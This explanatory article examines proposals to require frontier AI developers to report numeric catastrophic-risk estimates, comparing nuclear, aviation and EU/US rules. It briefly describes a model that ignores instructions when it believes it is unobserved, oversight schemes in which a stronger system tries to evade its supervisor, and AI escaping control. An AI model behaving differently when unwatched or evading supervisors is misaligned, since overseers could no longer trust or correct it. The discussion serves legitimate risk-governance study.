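# Requiring frontier AI developers to submit numeric estimates of catastrophic risk

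## What does it mean to require a risk number from an AI developer?

A numeric reporting requirement would oblige frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to estimate the probability that their models will cause a catastrophe and to publish the estimates or file them with a regulator. Catastrophe here means very large harm from one incident. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have worked with estimated probabilities of disaster since at least the 1980s, but the practice is new in AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's AI Act, the California law and company commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave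 the method undefined.

### The parts of an estimate

Suppose a developer files this (invented) sentence:

> We estimate a 0.2% chance per year (90% range: 0.02% to 2%) that our deployed models, with their current safeguards, materially contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people.

The 0.2% would mean little if any of those phrases were missing. "Materially contribute" needs a test of causation, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, start from the legal "but for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. That test alone covers too much, since a widely used model plays some small part in many events. They suggest that a threshold could count only harm that stems directly from the development, deployment or use of the model. Deaths in an attack that a terrorist planned with the model's help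 would count, but harm to workers displaced by AI would not. The filing also has to list the causes it covers. The US aerospace industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, then moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall limit hardly changed, since the separate limits had added up to 90 in a million. An AI developer's figure for biological attacks alone will similarly be lower than its figure for attacks of every sort.

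The filing's estimate covers one year. A risk figure needs a stated period because 0.2% a year, at a constant rate, comes to about 2% over a decade. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months may suit the business cycle, but they point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years, and a 12-month window would miss a project that the model helped to start. The filing doesn't specify a location, and probably shouldn't, because AI companies sell their services worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. US nuclear safety goals, by contrast, consider people within one mile or 50 miles of a plant.

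"Our deployed models" leaves out models the company runs only in-house, which matter a lot if the worry is that an AI system escapes control before release. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the estimate covers the bare model or the whole product. Jackson and colleagues choose the whole product, including its tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). One company's figure also doesn't describe the risk from the whole industry. If five developers each had an independent annual risk of 0.2%, the chance of at least one such incident in a year would be about 1%.

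The phrase "with their current safeguards" makes the estimate conditional on those safeguards. Refusal training, filters and account monitoring should all lower the estimate, and a regulator who wants to know by how much needs a second estimate with the safeguards off.

The range from 0.02% to 2% shows how unsure the estimators are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects such ranges even for reactors, whose parts engineers know far better. Its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) states that no single number can capture the results and that analysts give the frequency of each outcome as a distribution of values. With a range this wide, it matters which middle value the developer reports. If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the median is 0.2% and the mean is about 0.53%.

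The probabilities that people in the industry give publicly lack most of these parts. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, a figure repeated in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026). Hubinger's estimate specifies an outcome and a period but concerns AI in general, while Amodei's, in that short form, specifies neither a period nor a defined event. A regulator could learn nothing about a particular company's products from either estimate.

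### Risk and capability

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. It also gives Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

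Analysts combine many scenarios into one quantity, expected harm, by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the products: E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …. The invented filing does not contain enough information to do this. Two developers could both file 0.2% and have very different expected harms. If the first developer's 0.2% consists entirely of incidents with around 100 deaths, its expected harm is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 deaths a year. If the second developer's figure consists of 0.19% for incidents of that size and 0.01% for a pandemic with a million deaths, its expected harm is 0.19 + 100, or about 100 deaths a year, which is roughly 500 times as high. Regulators in other industries often address this by setting limits for several sizes of accident, in effect a curve of frequency against number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that approach to be much more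 common than a single pair of values, at least for fatalities.

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how well it finds flaws in software or answers a virologist's laboratory questions. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. The same score can go with different levels of risk. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon. Without AI, each has a 0.01% chance of killing more than 50 people, and a model that can explain the hard steps raises that to 0.03%. The yearly chance of such an attack then rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. If only one group a year were trying, the same model would raise the yearly chance from 0.01% to 0.03%. No test of the model can reveal how many groups are trying, what materials they can get or how well a health service would respond. Governments have some of this information, because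 they hold intelligence on malicious actors, and companies know their models' capabilities and usage, but neither has all the inputs.

Limits differ in the same way. A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards, and it serves as a stand-in for risk. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all relied on capability thresholds. (Some laws also use compute thresholds, which count the calculations that went into training a model. Koessler and colleagues regard these as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, and too crude for anything more.)

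Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds because a company that sets only capability thresholds may set them at quite different levels of risk in, for example, biology and cybersecurity without noticing. They also found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and had seldom asked how likely that was. But risk estimates are far more uncertain than the results of capability tests. They therefore recommend deciding first how much risk is acceptable, then building a risk model (an explicit set of scenarios from hazard to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step) and using it to find the capability at which risk would cross the limit. In the toy case, a limit of 0.2% a year would put the capability threshold at whatever test score corresponds to a 0.02% chance of success per group. The company would then base its decisions mainly on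 the test score. On this view, a duty to file a number would supplement capability tests, because it would force the developer to write down the reasoning that connects a score to a harm.

### Absolute and marginal risk

In the toy case, the absolute risk with the model is 0.3% a year, and the marginal risk, which is the part the model adds, is 0.2 percentage points. A developer could defend filing either number. Counting every successful attack in which the attackers used the model gives 0.3% if all ten groups used it, and applying the but-for test gives 0.2%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the baseline risk without language models, from historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much the use of language models adds.

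Marginal risk is an appealing measure of what a company is responsible for. A release that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible adds very little risk, by the reasoning of the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal figures where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

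The baseline is hard to choose. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or a world that also contains the company's own previous model, and the choice can hide growth in total risk. A company that releases five models in a row, each adding 0.05 percentage points over the one before, could report 0.05 every time while the total rises by 0.25. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors will probably release, each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A baseline without AI also requires records of attacks carried out without it, which Jackson and colleagues expect to become harder to obtain as attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to detect. And if the feared event is an AI system escaping human control, there is no baseline risk to subtract, because the event could not happen without the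 system.

### A ladder of duties

A law could ask for much less than the invented filing, or for more. The possible duties form a ladder, from the lightest to the most demanding:

1. Assess the risk in any form. The developer has to examine catastrophic risk and document its findings, and a narrative would do.
2. State the risk in words or bands. "Unlikely, with severe impact" would satisfy this duty, and so would "between 0.1% and 1% a year". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk scores, matrices and probability distributions, and the estimates may be qualitative, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) records. The UK government's National Risk Register uses bands to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.
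3. State a number. The developer files its 0.2% and chooses how to arrive at it.
4. State a number by a prescribed method. The regulator, or a standard that it endorses, lays down what the estimate must cover and how analysts should build it.
5. Stay under a numeric limit. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

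A proposal can require only a number, prescribe how to estimate it, or also set a limit on it. With only a number, a regulator can ask why it is 0.2% and not 2%, but two companies' numbers are hard to compare if the companies chose different events, baselines and methods. Prescribing a method would help, but it would mean fixing one while, according to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. A numeric limit attaches consequences to the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that this gives companies an incentive to produce a low one. For now, they would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might oblige the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically blocking a release. Touzet and colleagues sketch a stricter arrangement in which developers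 build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance before certifying a system for deployment.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who can read the figure. A confidential filing can describe the scenarios behind the number, including the steps where a model would help an attacker most, and the regulator can check them against intelligence that the company lacks. Publication would let outside scientists, investors and the press read the estimate, but the developer would have to remove some of the detail they would need to check it. A law could also make the headline figure and its range public but restrict access to the full risk model. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure.

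### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the usual model for such a duty, because operators build numerical risk models and the regulator uses them. Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975 and which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. Analysts still list initiating events such as a broken cooling pipe, estimate how often each occurs, trace the combinations of further failures that would damage the reactor core, and add up the frequencies. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2020) separates three levels of analysis: level 1 covers damage to the core, level 2 adds the release of radioactivity, and level 3 adds injury to the public and damage to the environment. Under eCFR's *§ 50.71 Maintenance of records, making of reports* (2026), part of the US federal code,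 the holder of a combined licence (one that covers both construction and operation) must develop a level 1 and a level 2 assessment by the scheduled date for first loading fuel, cover the events for which NRC-endorsed standards exist, and upgrade the assessment every four years. Operators use these models to find weak points and plan maintenance, and the NRC uses them to direct inspections and judge how serious an equipment failure is. Their role is growing. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that an optional licensing route the NRC affirmed in March 2026 makes them central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning. The model fits AI imperfectly, because engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of general-purpose systems in open-ended use. The invented filing also counts deaths,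 which corresponds to a level 3 analysis. That level has the largest uncertainties, and § 50.71 does not require it of reactor operators.

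## Who has proposed such a requirement, and what exactly do they ask for?

Researchers want numeric risk estimates from AI developers for different purposes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to set a maximum probability of catastrophe and bar any system from the market until its developer shows that it meets the limit. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest that companies use estimates alongside other evidence to inform their decisions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI, partly to create political pressure.

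### Limits that decide whether a model may go ahead

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on AI development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer first supplies affirmative evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A regulator could therefore stop a project without first finding a danger. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a procedure. A regulator lists categories of risk and sets an acceptable probability for each, and the developer must then show that its development and deployment practices keep each risk below its limit.

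The paper includes a table of possible limits. It gives 1 in 100,000 each for biological weapons, cyberattacks, other major threats to national security, and AI systems escaping human control. Misinformation and discrimination get 1 in 10,000, and an economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power gets 1 in 1,000. The paper offers these figures only as illustrations, and the figures would need work before anyone could apply them, because the table gives no time period. If 1 in 100,000 is a yearly limit, a developer could run a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 over a decade. If it applies to each model, a developer releasing five models a year could run a total risk of about 1 in 2,000 over the same decade. The table also gives loss of control the same limit as a cyberattack that harms national security, although it describes loss of control as something that could lead to human extinction,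 and the outcomes could differ enormously in size.

Both papers cite a nuclear standard that shows how easy it is to omit a figure's unit. *Taking control* presents the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 0.1% as the maximum chance that a reactor increases cancer risks for people living nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the figure means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. If, say, 200 people in 100,000 die of those other causes each year, the reactor may add up to 0.2 deaths per 100,000, or 2 in a million, which is far below 0.1%.

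To show that they meet the limits, developers could submit evidence about a model's behaviour in tests, its internal workings and how the company trained it. In one test described in the paper, a developer would have to distinguish two models with identical outputs by examining only their internals. One of the models has learned to disregard instructions when it infers that nobody is paying attention. Wasil and colleagues also want regulators to look at information security, safety culture and emergency plans. All this evidence could give a regulator good reason to be more or less confident, but none of it is a probability. A developer would still need a risk model to get from a passed test to 1 in 100,000. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case.

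A developer can also argue for safety without giving a probability. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies might have to submit, before starting a large training run, a structured case that it is acceptably safe. The case would cover expected capabilities and risks, information security and testing plans. External assessors could comment on it, and in time regulators might have to approve the run. A careful narrative could satisfy this duty, so it sits on the lowest rung of the ladder of duties, even though the eventual penalty, being refused permission to train, is severe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for explicit thresholds, with developers responsible for making the safety case and governments building the capacity to check it.

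Russell's position is the strictest. In a written statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, he said developers should have to make a rigorous demonstration to regulators. He later added a numeric limit. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview from December 2025 gives his maximum for catastrophic outcomes as 1 in 100 million a year. Stellar Moments' summary of a question-and-answer session gives the same figure for human extinction. It also reports his view that society can tolerate lesser harms more often; for example, an AI system impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments would set the maximum for each type of consequence. Developers would need approval before deployment, instead of paying a fine after a disaster.

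Russell often makes the case by comparing AI with nuclear power. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20% and engineers at leading laboratories had told him 60 or 70%. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him as saying that AI was therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing 10–70% by 1 in 10 million actually gives a factor of 1 to 7 million, and his factor fits the stricter limit of 1 in 100 million better. He also compares a yearly limit with probabilities that have no stated period. A 25% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years would be about 2.8% a year, which is still about 280,000 times his limit. The gap is therefore still large after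 these corrections, but the probabilities for AI are opinions, some of them told to Russell in private, and do not come from a risk model of any particular system.

*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes an essay that Dario Amodei published in September 2026 as a call for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development and to include more outside observers. Russell objected to merely slowing down. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wants a barrier that a company can cross only by demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties, and he reads Amodei's essay as asking for the same thing. He cites aeroplanes and medicines as products that already face such a barrier. A system either has a safety property or lacks it, so a developer could meet this version of the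 demand with a proof or a passing score, without estimating any probability.

### Mandatory modelling and the five-industry survey

Regulators elsewhere use both probabilities and pass/fail thresholds, according to Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI. Under the arrangement described above, regulators would compare developers' audited risk models with preset limits. Developers would submit an amount of harm, such as economic damage or the number of lives affected, and its probability. The models would have to follow explicit scenarios and account for links between steps, since an attacker who succeeds at one hard step may well be skilled enough to succeed at the next. For two steps that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1% if the steps are independent, but 5% if success at the first raises the chance of success at the second to 50%.

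Touzet and colleagues offer this arrangement as one coherent option and do not say that governments must adopt it. They leave policymakers to decide who should mandate the modelling, who should audit it, whether to publish the results and how much risk society should accept. Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both this paper and *Affirmative safety*, and both have the regulator set a limit in advance. The papers differ on what the developer should submit. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, can hide failures that its writers never looked for because they set out to prove safety. They would use the risk model as an input to a safety case, not replace it with one.

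Their proposal is based on a survey of nuclear power, civil aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. The survey distinguishes probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often many different accidents would happen, from deterministic analysis, which checks whether a system survives a fixed list of severe accidents regardless of how likely they are. Nuclear regulators require deterministic analysis as a baseline. For instance, a plant must withstand the sudden loss of its cooling water even if a safety system fails at the same time. Probabilistic models gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. Aircraft manufacturers estimate the likelihood and severity of hazards, but an aircraft must also be able to climb after an engine fails at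 the worst moment of take-off.

Banks rely more heavily on probabilities. A bank may calculate, for example, that it has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million on a portfolio in one day. That figure doesn't show how much the bank could lose on the remaining days, and regulators also make banks show that they could survive a sharp market fall or a severe recession. In cybersecurity, insurers want estimates in money, but many organisations don't share data on breaches, and attackers adapt to new defences. AI misuse has both problems too, so cybersecurity is probably a better guide than nuclear power to how hard its risks are to estimate.

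The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the hardest of the five cases to reconcile with a numeric rule. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. Inspectors accept only evidence from observations, measurements or tests that someone can check, such as a demonstration of the hull's strength at a given depth. Engineers may still use probabilities for new hazards that have no record of such evidence, as one team did for lithium-ion battery fires. AI is also a new technology with a short record, so an analogy with submarines would support using estimates to guide design but not to make the final decision on release.

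Touzet and colleagues found that regulators in the five industries they surveyed often make risk modelling compulsory, and that international standards often specify how to do it, so a duty on AI developers would have precedents. All five industries also use some deterministic tests. Touzet and colleagues therefore argue that AI needs both, and that the probability of some harms "must" be zero. For those worst catastrophes, they want proofs of safety, and an estimate below a limit would not satisfy them. They accept that current AI systems cannot supply such proofs, since training produces a model whose internal logic its developers do not fully understand. Their standard of zero is stricter than the standards in the industries they surveyed. Passing deterministic tests shows that a reactor can survive the accidents it was tested against, but other accidents remain possible. The survey also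 doesn't establish how much of these industries' safety record is due to risk modelling, and Touzet and colleagues claim only that it is part of the explanation.

### Estimates that inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds. They also ask regulators to explore them, because they consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable. They do not demand a law either. Their main contribution to the debate is to distinguish two uses of a risk threshold.

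In direct use, a company estimates the risk of a planned release and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Most industries with risk thresholds use them this way. Many set two limits. An activity cannot go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and if the risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In indirect use, the approach already described, the estimate only helps to set capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

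The invented filing from the previous section shows why Koessler and colleagues prefer indirect use for now. If the limit were 0.2% a year, the same as the filing's estimate, the range around that estimate would run from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit, and the decision to release would depend on which value the company picked. Under indirect use, a poor estimate may still lead to a badly placed capability threshold, but the company doesn't have to make a new estimate while a finished product is waiting, and the final decision depends on capability tests, which are more certain. Koessler and colleagues would keep direct use as a supplement for cases where a capability threshold has missed a danger or gone out of date.

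They give several arguments for risk thresholds. A threshold directly concerns harm to society, whereas a capability or an amount of computing power may turn out to be harmless. It also lets a regulator limit the risk without prescribing safeguards, so companies can look for cheaper and better ones. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to declare whatever risk it estimates acceptable, and helps to ensure that somebody acts on the estimate. They also cite the ability to divide safety spending sensibly between dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but concede that a company could do this without a limit, since it needs only estimates in a common unit. This benefit is therefore also an argument for the lighter duty of stating a number.

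Koessler and colleagues' main argument against such a limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, catastrophes are rare, and AI may be able to cause one in ways nobody has thought of. AI is also a general-purpose technology, so a developer can't foresee everything people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues answer that this is a reason to specify which effects count. Setting the limit also means putting a value on human lives and deciding how cautious to be, which people will disagree about. But companies already make that choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

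The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because a company that can't change a limit fixed in advance may still be tempted to adjust the assumptions behind its estimate. The paper suggests bringing in more assessors, including external ones, and giving each a different part of the problem. One might estimate how much a model helps an attacker to come up with a biological weapon, another how much it helps to acquire the materials, and others how much it helps with production and release. An assessor who handled only one step would find it harder to steer the total towards a desired answer. Regulators could ask for the full reasoning behind an estimate, and might have to make their own estimates.

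Koessler and colleagues leave companies considerable discretion. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, because the capabilities bring substantial benefits or because it has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. Russell's limit would not permit this. The disagreement depends largely on how good the estimates are, and Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should have a more direct role if estimates become more reliable.

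### Figures for public debate

In May 2025, Tegmark called on companies that are building superintelligence to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, which PC Gamer quotes him describing as "the probability that we will lose control over it". The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project. Before the first test, the project's scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark thinks a company's good feeling about its system is not enough, and he wants several companies to agree on a standard approach and carry out the calculation. He hopes this would create the political pressure needed to make companies comply with safety measures. PC Gamer reports that his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

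A paper he co-wrote gives an idea of what such a calculation could involve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that aviation and nuclear power have numeric safety standards, while most guarantees about the supervision of advanced AI have been qualitative. They study a scheme in which a trusted AI model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Each supervisor and each supervised system has a skill rating like a chess player's, and the gap between the ratings gives the supervisor's chance of success:

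p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the supervisor's rating and H is the rating of the system that tries to evade the supervisor. A supervisor rated 400 points higher succeeds about 91% of the time. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three such steps all succeed only about 75% of the time, leaving about a 25% chance that supervision fails.

That 25% depends on assuming that the supervised system is trying to escape. To get the probability that Tegmark asks for, a company would also have to estimate how likely a real system is to try, and whether skill in a simplified game carries over to a real laboratory. A calculation may therefore look much more exact than the judgements that go into it. Companies that agreed on the same formula could at least compare their assumptions, which would be of some use in a public argument.

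Contributors to online AI safety forums have made a simpler proposal, that each laboratory publish its leaders' views on a page of its website. The leaders might give their probability that AI from any developer kills more than a billion people, and their probability that the company's own AI does so within five years. They could also give separate figures for an AI takeover and for terrorism that uses AI. One contributor would welcome even a very optimistic page, because it would give outsiders a definite claim to dispute. The figures would be opinions, and no company would have to build a risk model or pass an audit.

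Such a page would at least commit the company to a position. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was personal, as Franzen notes, so readers cannot infer Anthropic's position from it. Joint statements may not provide a company's estimate either. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the sentence Wasil and colleagues quote from it contains no probability.

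Forum contributors disagree about how much a company would be harmed by publishing a candid risk estimate. If one company published a 10% chance of killing a billion people and its rivals published nothing, business customers might prefer the rivals, and regulators might focus on the company that published. Companies could avoid this by publishing on the same day, although competition law might make this hard to coordinate. Others doubt that the harm would be large, since Amodei has given alarming figures in interviews without any obvious loss of business for Anthropic. This is only weak evidence, because a chief executive's remark is easier to dismiss than a company's official estimate. A legal duty on all frontier developers would remove the disadvantage of going first, but it would also turn a voluntary statement of opinion into a filing that company lawyers would want to review.

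### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who estimates | What they estimate | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Developer | Risk in each category the regulator lists | Regulator | The number decides: the developer must show that risk is below the limit |
| Russell | Developer | Probability of each type of harm, including extinction | Regulator | The number decides: no deployment without approval |
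| Touzet and colleagues (one option) | Developer | Quantity and probability of harm, from scenarios | Independent auditors, then regulator | The number decides, with proofs of safety for the worst harms |
| Koessler and colleagues | Company, with external assessors if required | Likelihood and severity of harm | Regulator, perhaps with its own estimates | The number informs capability thresholds and release decisions |
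| Tegmark | Several companies, by a shared method | Probability of losing control of superintelligence | Open | Public debate and political pressure |
| Forum contributors | Company leaders | Their own beliefs about mass death from AI | The public | Public debate |

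## What do current laws and bills require?

None of the main EU and US rules for frontier developers requires a numeric probability of catastrophe. The EU's rules come closest, because a developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, though it may do so in words. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to assess catastrophic risk and report on it in whatever form they choose. Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Other proposals include a 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, and a proposal that several senators discussed in September 2026.

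The table shows where these texts fall on the ladder of duties from the first section. Rung 1 is an assessment in any form, rung 2 is an estimate in words or bands, rung 3 is a number, rung 4 is a number produced by a prescribed method, and rung 5 is a numeric limit.

| Text | Position in December 2026 | What the developer must supply | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words, bands or numbers | 2, for those who follow the Code |
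| California SB 53 | In force | Risk assessments in any form | 1 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Risk assessments in any form | 1 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Risk assessments in any form | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Risk assessments in any form, unless a later regulation sets one | 1 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Not enacted | Information for government tests | None: the government would assess the risk |
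| Anthropic's draft bill | Not enacted | Test results and risk assessments in any form | 1 |
| Senate proposal | Talks stalled in September | Proof of reasonable precautions | 1 at most |

### Estimating risk under the EU Code

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must assess and mitigate the risk, which the Act defines by the probability and severity of harm, but the Act does not explain how to estimate either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice it published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have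 these duties.

A company that signs the Code first lists the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for each. It then tests the model and gathers other information, such as records of past incidents, forecasts of general trends and the views of expert panels. It must also build a risk model from the scenarios (Measure 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). The Code's examples of acceptable estimates are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", an "unlikely" probability paired with a "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

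One company could therefore comply by filing "moderate" for biological attacks, and another by filing "0.1–1% a year, with €1–10 billion in damage". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives these reports, could not tell from the two filings which company's model was more dangerous. The word "moderate" does not separate how likely the harm is from how bad it would be. The Code's own numeric example is also incomplete, because it gives a percentage but no time period.

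The duty could become stricter without a change in the text. Measures 3.3 and 3.4 both require methods that are at least state of the art. If most companies began to estimate these risks numerically, the AI Office could argue that a one-word score no longer met that standard. A company could reply that Measure 3.4 expressly allows qualitative estimates and that, as Jackson and colleagues found, specialists have not agreed on what the state of the art is. The company probably has the better argument, since a general requirement about methods is a weak basis for removing an option that the same measure grants. But the company might still have to show that it used a serious method to reach a score of "moderate".

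### Who sets the limit under the Code

Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines a series of tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. The company may also include risk estimates in the definition.

The company also has to justify its claim that the tiers keep the risk acceptable. This resembles the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that they would have the company choose an acceptable level of risk first. Under the Code, the company could start from a test score and defend that score in prose.

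The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do and for attackers who get round the safeguards. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company whose past assessments proved too optimistic would have reason to leave a larger margin. This adjustment is easier to make with numbers than with words, because a record of calling risks "low" gives little indication of how large it should be.

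Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the risk again, and if necessary keep the model off the market or withdraw it. These consequences are as serious as those of a numeric limit on rung 5, but the signatory itself defines what risk is acceptable and decides whether its model exceeds it.

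The company sends its estimates to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes the results of the risk modelling and the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities, which is close to a second estimate with the safeguards off. The company updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

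The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may see much less, because signatories commit only to publishing summaries where necessary. A company that chose to estimate its risks in numbers could therefore keep those estimates from the public.

### Forecasting when a model will reach the next tier

Measure 1.1 asks for something closer to a number. For each risk with tiers, a signatory has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. An invented forecast might read:

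> We estimate a 10% chance of exceeding the current tier by March 2027, a 50% chance by September 2027 and a 90% chance by December 2028.

This forecast concerns a capability rather than a harm, but the AI Office could check it fairly soon. If a company gave September 2027 as its median date for several risks but exceeded most of the tiers in January, the AI Office would have reason to distrust its later forecasts. An estimated 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe is much harder to check, because even if the estimate were exactly right, such an event would occur once every 500 years on average.

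Companies may base their forecasts partly on estimates they produce together. A taskforce of signatories met on 27 March 2026 to discuss risk forecasts that would be aggregated and anonymised. Pooling forecasts would help companies protect their release plans while still showing the AI Office roughly when the industry expects more dangerous models. But it would also make it harder for the AI Office to question individual companies. If four companies expected to pass a tier in 2027 and a fifth in 2030, an anonymous average would hide the disagreement, and the AI Office would not know to ask the fifth company why its forecast differed.

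### What the Commission can enforce

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose fines. These powers also apply to companies that haven't signed the Code, because the duty to assess systemic risk comes from the Act. Those companies have to show by other means that they comply.

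Giving numbers remains optional under the Code, even with the Commission's new powers. If a company described a risk only as "moderate", the Commission would find it hard to fine the company for omitting a percentage. But it could ask for the risk model behind that rating and run its own tests to check whether the company had described the AI model's capabilities accurately.

### The three state laws

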